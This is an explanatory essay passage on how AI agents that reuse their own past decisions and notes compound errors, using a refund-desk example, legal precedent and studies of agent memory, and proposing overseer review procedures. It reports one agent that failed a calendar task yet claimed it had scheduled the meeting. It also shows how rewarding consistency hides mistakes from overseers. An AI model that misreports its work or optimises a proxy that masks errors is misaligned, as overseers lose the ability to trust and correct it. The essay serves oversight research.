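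### Deciding the old cases again

One possible safeguard is to have a model decide each past case again, from its facts alone, before the agent relies on it. Yao and colleagues tested this on 468 past cases under invented policies, after reversing a quarter of the decisions at random. They tried four versions, with either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku checking the cases one at a time or partly in batches.

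The test measured how far seeing wrong past decisions moved DeepSeek's new decisions in the same direction. Without a check, the shift was 15.7 points. The goal was to remove at least 70% of that shift. The four versions of the check removed an estimated 31–50%, and the test was too small to rule out that they removed none of it. The checkers also made mistakes, which DeepSeek then saw as precedents.

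A further analysis counted only movement towards the decisions that the researchers had reversed. By that measure, the check reduced the shift from 18 points to 6 or less. When the reversed decisions were the ones a search would find most often, it reduced the shift from 40 points to between 5 and 10. Hiding the old decisions worked about as well against random errors, but left a shift of 17 points in this harder test. Re-deciding therefore seems to remove most of the harm from a corrupted record while adding some new errors.

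Rechecking would probably work less well on a real log. The researchers chose which decisions to reverse, so the checker had no particular tendency to make the same errors. DeepSeek had also helped to define the correct answers, since most of the stored cases were ones it had decided the same way twice. In the shop's log, the errors would be the agent's own. If it refused Omar because it misreads the policy, it will probably refuse him again when it rechecks his case, and the refusal will stay in the log with a second decision supporting it.

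### Agents that copy their own work

Many agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and consult it when they get a similar one. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents over sequences of 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. One answered questions about hospital records, another planned routes for a self-driving car, and the third identified attacks on computer networks. The more a new task resembled a remembered one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right.

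The researchers compared four rules for what to remember. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent remembered | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of starting examples | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| The examples and everything it did | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| The examples and work a model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| The examples and work that matched the right answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

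Two of the agents performed worse when they remembered everything than when they learned nothing new, and the third performed no better. In the driving task, Xiong and colleagues also replaced the remembered outputs with correct ones, changing nothing else, and performance improved immediately. When the agent kept all its work, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened as the tasks went on, which suggests that errors in memory were producing further errors.

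The best rule needs an answer key, which the refund manager doesn't have. The realistic substitute is a model's approval, which helped with hospital records but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with just its starting examples. Deleting memories that had led to poor results improved the network agent from 63% to 68% when the researchers judged those results by the right answers, but lowered it from 61% to 53% when a model judged them.

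Agents also write summaries and rules based on past work, and a rule can affect many more tasks than a single remembered case. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error in one rule can spread to later ones. The agent follows the rule, and its actions go into the record. When the agent later reviews the record for lessons, it writes a new rule containing the same error. Deleting the original rule doesn't correct the records it influenced or the rules based on them.

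To look for this cycle, Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use went with lower success, then traced which later rules came from records made under a flagged one. In most of the six settings they examined, these later rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is weak evidence of inheritance, because agents could be using certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which fail more often anyway. A direct comparison is more convincing. In four settings, agents that discarded each rule after one use did better than agents that stored it, though both kept their records of what had happened. On simulated household chores, the gap was 28 points for Llama 4 Scout and 3 points for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

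A decision that was right when the agent made it can also be wrong by the time the agent reuses it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models a calendar, a task list and a mail program. After the agent had used a tool successfully, they changed one detail of how it worked. In one test, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The new name was in the tool description that the agent received with its next request. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote "attendees", the calendar saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting.

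When the documentation didn't explain what the values meant, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with current experience 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%. With full documentation, experienced agents still failed on most tasks after a change, because they seldom looked anything up. More practice lowered the success rate of agents with outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

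Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Including an instruction to read the documentation in the request worked almost perfectly when the documentation held the answer, but was useless when it didn't. Having agents inspect the result of each action and correct it raised success to 91% with full documentation and 69% without, but more than doubled the number of model calls. This remedy has no exact equivalent at the refund desk, because an agent can see that a saved meeting lacks its participants, but a wrongly refused refund looks the same in the database as a correctly refused one.

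Memory also has benefits. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a programming agent solved up to 43% of a set of hard tasks with memory and 35% without. But with memory it failed some tasks that it could solve without it. The researchers traced 115 such failures to decisions that memory had visibly shaped, and found that the agent tended to apply an old solution without checking whether it suited the new problem.

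### From one refusal to a consistent record

A single mistake at the refund desk could spread to later cases. Suppose a hospital stay is plainly a good reason for a late return, but on Monday the agent wrongly refuses Omar, who had been in the hospital. On Tuesday, Priya writes with almost the same story. The agent finds Omar's case, follows it, and logs a second refusal. By Thursday, a search for hospital stays returns three refusals. On Friday, the agent writes in its notes that hospital stays do not excuse late returns. It now also refuses customers whose messages would never have led it to Omar's case. If the manager discovers the mistake and deletes Omar's case, the note and the other refusals remain.

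A consistency check will flag Dana's refund, the only correct decision in the group, because it conflicts with all the others. A manager who sees forty refusals and one refund may well conclude that the refund was the error and change the agent so that it refuses cases like Dana's too.

Copying past decisions can make an agent's mistakes come in runs without making them more frequent. Suppose an agent would get 10% of hospital requests wrong if it decided each one from scratch, but 90% of the time it copies its decision on the previous hospital request instead. It is still wrong 10% of the time on average, because it is as likely to copy a right answer as a wrong one. But once it makes a mistake, it keeps repeating it until it decides a request from scratch and gets it right. That has a 9% chance of happening at each request, so the average run of mistakes lasts about 11 requests.

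More decisions end up wrong if the agent copies wrong refusals more readily than correct refunds, as the results for DeepSeek suggest it might in close calls. Suppose it copies a wrong refusal 90% of the time but a correct refund only 50% of the time. After a correct refund, the next decision is wrong 5% of the time. After a wrong refusal, the next decision is right 9% of the time. The share of wrong decisions eventually settles at 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%.

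| Per 1,000 hospital requests | Decides each afresh | Copies all decisions equally | Copies wrong refusals more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 | 357 |
| Neighbouring decisions that differ | 180 | 18 | 64 |
| Average length of a run of mistakes | 1.1 | 11 | 11 |

The agent in the last column makes more than three times as many mistakes as the one that decides each request afresh, but its neighbouring decisions differ only about a third as often. A manager who relied on those differences to judge the agent would think the change had helped.

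### Small steps in one direction

A record of decisions can also drift even if each one seems defensible on its own. Suppose a customer who was in hospital tries to return a kettle 90 days after buying it, and the agent reasonably refuses. The next request, made at 75 days, looks much like that one, so the agent refuses again. It then refuses requests made at 62, 51, 43 and 37 days, each time because the request is only a little stronger than the last one it refused. If the 37-day request had come first, the agent would have approved it.

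None of these decisions breaks the a fortiori constraint, because each request is stronger than the ones already refused. But each new refusal widens the range of requests the agent must refuse. Dana's refund on day 34 would eventually stop the drift, because the agent could not refuse someone with the same excuse and a shorter delay. If the log held only refunds, up to day 34, the cutoff could instead move later, to day 37, day 43 and beyond. Two shops with the same policy and the same agent could end up with different rules because their customers' requests arrived in a different order.

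The same drift can happen in courts. In a chapter of *Philosophical Foundations of Precedent*, edited by Endicott, Kristjánsson and Lewis, the philosopher Adam Rigoni calls it "legal creep" and asks whether it is a cause for concern. One reason for concern at the refund desk is that nobody decides to change the policy. The manager could compare every pair of requests in the log without finding a contradiction. To notice the drift, she has to compare recent decisions with the policy, or with cases she decided before the drift began.

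In the experiment with the nine policies, showing DeepSeek correct past refusals of weaker requests reduced its approvals from 55% to 29%, and even showing it correct past approvals of stronger requests reduced them to 44%. If these effects carried over to a long series of decisions, an accurate log would gradually make the agent stricter. But Yao and colleagues tested single decisions with past cases they had written themselves, and they left testing on a natural stream of requests for later work.

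### Why courts repeat mistakes

Common law courts have several reasons for following precedents they believe to be wrong. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known one in a 1932 dissent, where he argued that in most matters it is more important to have a settled rule than the right one. People can draft contracts and buy houses under an imperfect rule as long as they know what it is.

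*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that because two disputes are rarely identical, precedent matters most when it makes judges ignore differences, even relevant ones, for the sake of stability and predictability. On this view, a legal system that people can rely on must accept some unwarranted uniformity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that predictability can justify following some wrong decisions, but says this benefit must be weighed against how bad the rule is. This supports giving courts more freedom to abandon clearly bad precedents than many common law courts have. The entry is more sceptical of the related argument that people expect courts to follow past decisions. People have a right to expect this only if courts already have such a practice, so the expectation can't by itself justify the practice. Similarly, a supplier that sells a company stationery in January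 isn't entitled, on that basis alone, to expect another order in June.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that fairness to the earlier party is not a reason to repeat a mistaken decision. If Omar lost his $60, it may seem unfair for Priya to keep hers when her case is the same. But if the decision against Omar was too harsh, someone should put it right if they can, and harming Priya doesn't help him. If an earlier decision was too generous, the first person was lucky, and nobody else has a claim to the same luck. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point in *Leviathan* in 1651, where he wrote that a judge's error does not oblige him, or any other judge, to repeat it.

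The law professor Peter Westen made a more radical objection in a 1982 article, *The Empty Idea of Equality*. We can't know that Omar and Priya are alike without a rule that specifies which facts matter, such as a rule that customers who were in hospital get refunds. That rule already entitles Priya to a refund, even if the shop wrongly refused Omar. Adding that she should be treated like other people who were in hospital gives no further guidance. Westen's argument undermines the idea that a match has value of its own, though a mismatch between Omar and Dana can still be evidence that the shop misapplied its rule.

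Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, argues that consistency alone gives courts no reason to follow an unjust precedent. He rejects arguments from equality and from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory that the law should have "integrity". In his view, only practical benefits can justify following such a precedent, so courts should openly weigh those benefits against the harm.

These objections are strongest when the earlier decision was wrong, and much weaker when the rules left the answer open. If the policy allows the shop either to accept or to reject a business trip as an excuse, then neither answer is a mistake, and Westen's rule doesn't determine which one to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that equality does count in such cases, so once the shop has chosen an acceptable answer, it should give later customers the same one.

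### When old decisions are cheap to reopen

The argument from fairness assumes that the first decision can't be changed. That is often true in court, where appeal deadlines pass and people arrange their lives around a judgment. Even after Congress corrected the crack cocaine penalties, it took eight years to extend the correction to people already in prison. But the shop can send Omar his $60 the same afternoon. It can then treat Omar and Priya equally by paying both, so consistency doesn't require it to refuse her.

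Mistakes in a customer's favour are harder to undo. The shop could ask a customer it refunded by mistake to return the money, but the customer may have spent it in good faith, and asking would damage goodwill. The shop can reasonably let that customer keep the money and still refuse the next person who asks.

Predictability matters at the refund desk too, but it is a weak reason to follow the log. Customers can't read one another's cases, so hardly any of them plan around an earlier decision. They read the published policy. If that policy is unclear, the shop can make customers' treatment more predictable by rewriting it than by having the agent follow the log. But a customer may rely on a promise the agent made to her directly. If the agent told Priya on day 20 that she could return the kettle after leaving hospital, the shop should honour that, even if the agent misread the policy.

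Brandeis thought courts could usually tolerate a mistaken rule because the legislature could change it. Where legislation could not practically fix the error, as with the US Constitution, he noted that the Supreme Court had often overruled itself. The shop's manager can change the policy any day. This may be a reason for the agent not to abandon one of her rulings on its own, since its copies might abandon it in some cases and not in others. But the agent has reason to follow the ruling only until she has looked at the problem, which could take an hour instead of the years a legislature might need.

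Judges also follow precedent because an earlier court may have understood the question better than they do. How much weight an earlier decision deserves depends on who made it and what they knew. If the manager spent an hour on a difficult request and phoned the courier, her answer is good evidence of what the shop should do in the next similar case. A decision the agent made in two seconds, with the same instructions and information it has today, adds almost nothing to what it could work out again. An agent that treats both decisions as equally authoritative gives its own old guesses too much weight.

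An agent therefore has the strongest reason to follow past decisions when the policy leaves a question open and a responsible person has settled it. If the manager decides that business trips don't count, the agent should refuse the next business traveller even if it would have chosen differently. If the agent made the first choice itself, following it still prevents arbitrary differences in how customers are treated, but the manager may never have approved the resulting rule. She can replace that rule for future customers without calling the old decisions errors.

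## How could an overseer use consistency checks?

A manager who can't read every decision can choose which ones to read, and one way is to pick cases where deciders disagree. Courts and government agencies with far larger caseloads than the refund desk face the same choice.

### Sending reviewers to the likeliest mistakes

The caseload of the US federal courts of appeals grew about fifteenfold between 1960 and 2010, and staff lawyers now draft many of the rulings. The largest of these courts, the Ninth Circuit, publishes about two binding opinions every working day, more than its judges can keep up with. Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, proposed using a computer model to direct the judges' attention by estimating from past rulings how often the court reverses decisions like the one in question.

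Copus derives two numbers from such estimates. A ruling's degree of error is the share of possible three-judge panels that would have ruled the other way. "Error" here means departing from what most colleagues would do, which may not mean breaking the rules. A case's degree of instability is the share of panels that would be in the minority, which can't exceed 50%. A high degree of error suggests that someone should reconsider the ruling, and high instability suggests that the law is unsettled.

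The refund manager can measure a decision's degree of error and a request's instability by rerunning the request. If the agent refunds Omar in 40 of 50 runs, the refusal he received has a degree of error of 80%, and his request has an instability of 20%.

A court can't rerun its cases, so Copus used a model to predict their outcomes. He trained it on 16,357 civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided between 1996 and 2010, then tested it on 1,890 from 2011 and 2012. Its inputs included the type of case, who had won in the lower court, which judge had presided and whether each side had a lawyer, but not the legal arguments. Given one decision that the court reversed and one that it upheld, the model would rate the reversed one as more likely to be reversed about 70% of the time.

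Judges dissented in 29% of the published rulings with an estimated degree of error above 70%, compared with 17% of all 498 published rulings that Copus counted. Later courts were also more likely to criticise or undo the rulings that the model flagged as suspect. So the estimates are informative, but most of the suspect rulings drew no dissent. The test also left out unpublished opinions, which make up almost 90% of the appeals courts' output, because judges rarely dissent from them or cite them.

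Such a model also learns a court's bad habits. Staff lawyers usually draft the rulings on appeals from people who have no lawyer. If judges have long approved those drafts without much thought, the model will learn that such appeals seldom succeed and will direct judges' attention to other cases. Copus suggests comparing these appeals only with one another, and thoroughly reviewing some randomly chosen cases that the model did not flag. He would use the model to direct judges' attention, not to recommend outcomes. His evidence comes from past cases, not from a court that has adopted the system.

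The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, uses a different kind of check daily. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called Insight that checks draft decisions for roughly 30 quality issues. It extracts the findings from the text, fetches facts such as the claimant's date of birth from the agency's records, and looks for conflicts. If a draft relies on a regulation that applies only at certain ages, Insight can check whether the claimant is the right age. It then alerts the staff, who decide how to resolve the issue.

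Insight checks whether a decision is consistent with itself and with agency policy, but doesn't compare it with decisions on like cases. A similar program at the refund desk might flag that the agent recorded Omar's hospital stay and then refused him for giving "no reason for the delay". It could catch that mistake without any information about Dana.

The best figures on Insight's effect come from the agency's own study of about 50,000 cases, which SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) summarises. Senior reviewers sent back 12.6% of the cases that analysts had prepared with Insight and 21.5% of those prepared without it. But analysts could choose whether to use the program, and the more careful ones may have used it more often. The auditors could not determine whether Insight had improved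 draft decisions at the hearing stage or reduced the number that came back from appeal. Appeals office staff had stopped tracking its performance after five months because they had to update the reports by hand. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations as limited.

Food inspectors around Seattle compared how they judged like cases. Notice & Comment's *Physician, Review Thyself!* describes a trial that randomly assigned half the inspection staff to peer review. For sixteen weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and each scored the violations independently. Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, according to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). The organisers then used the results to train staff on the violations that caused the most confusion.

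Some developers of AI agents now use disagreement in much the same way. Lin (2026), in *Why Your Agent Disagrees With Itself (And What To Do About It)*, describes agents that sort security alerts into harmless and suspicious. Her team runs the agent several times on each alert and sends the alert to a person if the verdict changes. In the team's experience, changing verdicts were a more useful signal than the model's own confidence scores. For some of these alerts, the verdict depended on a question the customer had never answered, such as whether it wanted to hear about failed attempts to guess passwords. Lin co-founded a company that sold this kind of product, so her account is not a neutral evaluation.

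### From a flagged pair to a fresh decision

The refund manager could combine these ideas into a procedure for handling pairs like Dana and Omar. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

The overseer starts with her list of features that should affect a decision about a late return, which she wrote before looking at any outcomes. A program then finds requests whose answers change between reruns, and pairs in which the agent refused the stronger request but approved the weaker one. She might read fifty pairs a week, starting with those that resemble many other requests, because a mistake there probably affects more customers. Copus's results and Lin's experience support using disagreement to find decisions worth reading, but the order in which she reads them is an inference.

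Next, she gives Omar's request to a member of staff who did not choose the pairs. The reviewer sees his original message, the order history and the policy in force that day, but not the agent's decision or its explanation. Dana's request arrives separately, mixed in with others that nobody flagged. If the two came together under the label "mismatch", the reviewer would know that the agent had decided for one customer and against the other, and might look for a difference to justify it. The manager also has to remove later events from the file, since a refund on Dana's account would reveal the outcome.

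One reason to hide the first decision comes from the appeals courts, though it rests on only one judge's recollection. Alex Kozinski, a former Ninth Circuit judge whom Copus quotes, described hearing staff lawyers present dozens of proposed rulings in a row, until the urge to approve the next one "becomes almost irresistible". The Seattle trial shows that independent scoring can reveal disagreement, but the 60% figure doesn't show that it improves decisions. Hiding the outcome is therefore a sensible precaution, but its benefit at a refund desk is unproven.

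Two reviewers then decide each request separately, and each writes a one-sentence reason. A model could re-decide the cases more cheaply, but it might repeat the agent's mistakes. If the reviewers disagree about Omar, the policy is probably unclear, and the manager should settle what the policy means before she blames the agent.

### Three possible findings

If both reviewers would refund Dana and Omar, the policy was clear and the refusal was wrong. The shop sends Omar his $60 and can leave the policy as it is. The manager still needs to know why the agent refused him, so she compares reruns of his request with reruns of a calmer version. If his tone was the cause, she might have the agent list the facts of each request before it decides, then repeat the test to see whether that helped.

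Now suppose the reviewers would refund Dana but refuse Omar because he, unlike Dana, had accepted a $20 credit on day 10 to keep the kettle despite a dented lid. The cases were not alike, so both outcomes stand. The manager adds "accepted a credit to keep the item" to the list of factors and reruns the comparison on the whole log. The reviewers gave this reason without knowing that Omar had been denied a refund, which makes it less likely to be an excuse.

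She should also read the reason the agent gave. If the agent refused Omar because "a hospital stay is not a good reason", it reached the right outcome for the wrong reason. A later search could return that reason and lead the agent to refuse someone who never accepted a credit.

The third possibility is that the mistake affected other customers too. The manager searches the log and finds forty others whom the agent refused despite a hospital stay, because of a note the agent wrote months ago. The earlier practice was wrong, so she withdraws the note and reopens all forty cases, along with any later decisions that relied on them. She should run this search after every error the reviewers find, since she can't tell from Omar's refusal alone whether it was a slip or part of a practice.

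| Finding | Policy | Agent | Stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision was wrong | Stays the same | Fix the cause and add both requests to its tests | Mark the decision as overturned and store the correct one |
| The cases differ | Add the factor if the policy omits it | Make sure it looks for the factor | Keep both outcomes and record the factor as the reason |
| The earlier practice was wrong | Correct or clarify the rule | Remove notes and instructions that contain the mistake | Withdraw every decision that followed the practice and decide those cases again |

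The shop should keep overturned decisions in an archive that the agent can't search, because deleting them would destroy the evidence of how often the agent goes wrong. Correcting the record helped the driving agent that Xiong and colleagues studied. The idea of reopening a whole practice comes from how courts overrule precedents, and its value for an agent is an inference.

### Reviewing decisions that match

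Reviewers who see only mismatches will never find the mistakes that the agent makes every time, so they also need a random sample of the requests that it decided consistently.

The size of the sample depends on the error rate that the manager wants to be able to detect. If a share *e* of the matching decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong decision is about (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that number has to be 5% or less, which gives

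*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*), or roughly 3/*e*.

Suppose the agent gives the same answer in every rerun for 4,800 of the week's 5,000 requests. At six minutes a review, the manager's options look like this:

| Error rate to detect | Wrong decisions a week | Requests to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 59 | 6 |
| 2% | 96 | 149 | 15 |
| 1% | 48 | 299 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 24 | 598 | 60 |

If she reviews 299 requests and finds no mistakes, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The agent could still be making up to 48 wrong decisions a week. If she finds three mistakes, her best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Measuring an error rate precisely takes a much larger sample than noticing a problem. She can spread the reviews over a month as long as neither the agent nor the policy changes in the meantime.

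The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they overlook one in five, she needs about 370 requests instead of 299.

A random sample can also miss a problem that affects only a small group. Say fifty customers a week mention a hospital stay, and the agent consistently refuses ten of them by mistake. The manager would have to review more than a thousand requests from the whole log to have a 95% chance of finding one of those ten, but only about a dozen if she sampled the hospital requests alone. Copus similarly suggests weighting a court's random checks towards groups of cases where the model might be unreliable.

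A large sample doesn't help if reviewers look for the wrong things. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes how the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had staff lawyers review a random 5–10% of its draft opinions. The Board was deciding 85,000 cases a year, so even a 5% sample would be 4,250 cases, enough to detect an error rate below 0.1%. Yet the researchers concluded that the Board's reported accuracy of 94% was inaccurate. One of them, David Ames, calls it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019).

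The Board still checks a random sample every month. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Board looks for certain types of error that it has defined itself, and has not fully assessed what causes the common ones. The refund manager can avoid being limited to predefined errors by asking her reviewers to decide each request from scratch.

### Rewarding an agent for consistency

A developer could find inconsistencies and then train the agent to avoid them. This is tempting because a program can reward matching answers without access to the correct answers.

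If the agent refunds a request with probability *p*, two runs match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The chance of a match is lowest when *p* is 50% and rises as *p* moves towards 0% or 100%. Rewarding matches therefore pushes the agent towards whichever answer it already gives more often.

Suppose an agent handles 100 difficult requests, with an 80% chance of being right on each of 60 and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. On average, it gets 60 right, and two runs disagree on 36. Now suppose training makes it always give the answer it used to give most often. It gets the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy is still 60%, but its runs no longer disagree, so the overseer has lost the best clue to the 40 mistakes.

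Results from real training may be better or worse than this arithmetic suggests. An agent could also get a perfect consistency score by refusing everyone, or by ignoring details that should matter. In the forecasting experiments described earlier, making forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

Letting an agent consult stored cases can make it more consistent without any training. Lin's team ran an agent on 93 security alerts three times each, and its verdict changed between runs for about 25% of them. When the agent could consult similar past cases and their labels, the figure fell to about 10%. The team did not measure whether the newly stable verdicts were correct, and an agent that copied wrong labels would also have become more consistent.

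A safer target would be accuracy on cases that people have decided, including pairs that need different answers. For example, the agent should refund a customer who was in hospital on the deadline and refuse an otherwise identical customer who forgot. The manager should also keep some of her consistency checks out of training. Copus cites the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people tend to corrupt a measure once important decisions depend on it. Similarly, a check that an agent has practised on is weak evidence of how it treats real customers. These precautions follow from the arithmetic and the earlier experiments, which did not test them on a refund agent.

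### Cases that people have decided

Accurate training and testing both need a set of decisions that the agent did not make. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build one, using requests for legal advice as their example. They collected 33 starting cases, many from an online forum, and held workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts discussed what kind of response an AI system should give, from a refusal to specific facts, and which details would change their minds.

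In one case, the owner of a mobile game company wanted a legal strategy. The experts thought it mattered where the company operated, whether children played the games and what data its advertisers collected. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the case, changing one of these details at a time. In one, the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it for themselves, and in a third they shared it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public correct the variants and rate how appropriate and how harmful each possible response would be.

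The refund manager could do the same with late returns. She might decide how to handle Dana's request if the return came on day 34, 45, 60 or 90, then repeat this with a shorter hospital stay. The agent could learn roughly where the boundary lies from her decisions, which would also help to stop the gradual drift described earlier.

The agent's own log grows by thousands of cases a week at almost no cost, and it contains the odd requests that customers really send. But the agent can learn little from it about what the shop wants beyond what the agent already believed. The manager can use the log to find inconsistencies and choose cases worth deciding, then let the agent treat only her decisions as precedents. When a new request resembles none of them, the agent can apply the written policy or ask her.

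Feng and colleagues did not test whether a model behaves better with their repository. The closest test is an experiment with online communities by Chen and Zhang, who also worked on the repository. Its results support using cases decided by people, but the communities already had long records of decisions, and a shop would have to create its own records.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) raises two objections to such repositories. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a set of examples doesn't fully determine how a model will extend them to a new case. And experts who choose which details to vary have already excluded other people's views of what matters. Caputo, who has since begun working with the repository's creators, would have the public choose the principles first and then use a model to generate cases that test them.

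The first objection also applies to the shop. A written reason beside each decision would narrow the possible readings, and the manager can test the agent on cases she has decided but kept out of the agent's record. The second objection is less pressing there, because a shop may set its own refund policy within the law.

### Cost, privacy and legitimacy

If two reviewers each decide the hundred requests in fifty flagged pairs, and one reviewer decides 299 matching requests, the work takes about 50 hours a week. That is a tenth of the time needed to read everything, but at $30 an hour it still costs $1,500 a week, the price of 25 kettles. The shop also has to pay for the reruns.

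A correction can protect more than one customer. If the manager finds that the agent counts the 30 days from the wrong date, fixing the error prevents it in every later week. She can also review more after a change to the model or policy and less when nothing has changed. A small shop might still reasonably settle for a monthly sample. Consistency checks don't require elaborate software, either. Social Security spent millions of dollars developing Insight, but it began as one employee's idea, and the agency tried it on a small scale before expanding it.

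Reviewers need customers' original messages, which may mention illnesses, deaths or family disputes to explain a late return. A permanent collection of past cases would keep those details long after the refund, and an agent that searches it might reveal one customer's story to another. Feng and colleagues edited some of their forum cases to protect the people who wrote them. The shop can go further by storing an invented version with the same relevant facts, such as "two nights in hospital, four days late", and deleting the original once the time for complaints has passed.

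Removing personal details may hide the cause of a mismatch, which could be a name or a turn of phrase. The manager can test for such effects by using invented names and reworded messages. For recent cases, a few reviewers may still have to see the originals.

Legitimacy is a harder problem, since the people whom these decisions affect usually have no say in which features count. Caputo argues that such choices should be open to democratic deliberation if they are going to govern people. Copus answers, for the courts, that his model would only direct the attention of judges, whom presidents nominate and the Senate confirms. This reply works less well for an AI agent, because its decision on a customer's request takes effect without any human attention unless the request is flagged or sampled.

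A shop can partly meet this objection by publishing the factors it uses, giving a reason for each refusal and letting any refused customer ask for a person to decide. Complaints would then reveal some of the agent's consistent mistakes, although customers who give up easily would still lose out. An agency that decides disability claims owes people more, because they can't take their claim to a competitor and may have far more than $60 at stake. It should let the public comment on the factors before an agent applies them.
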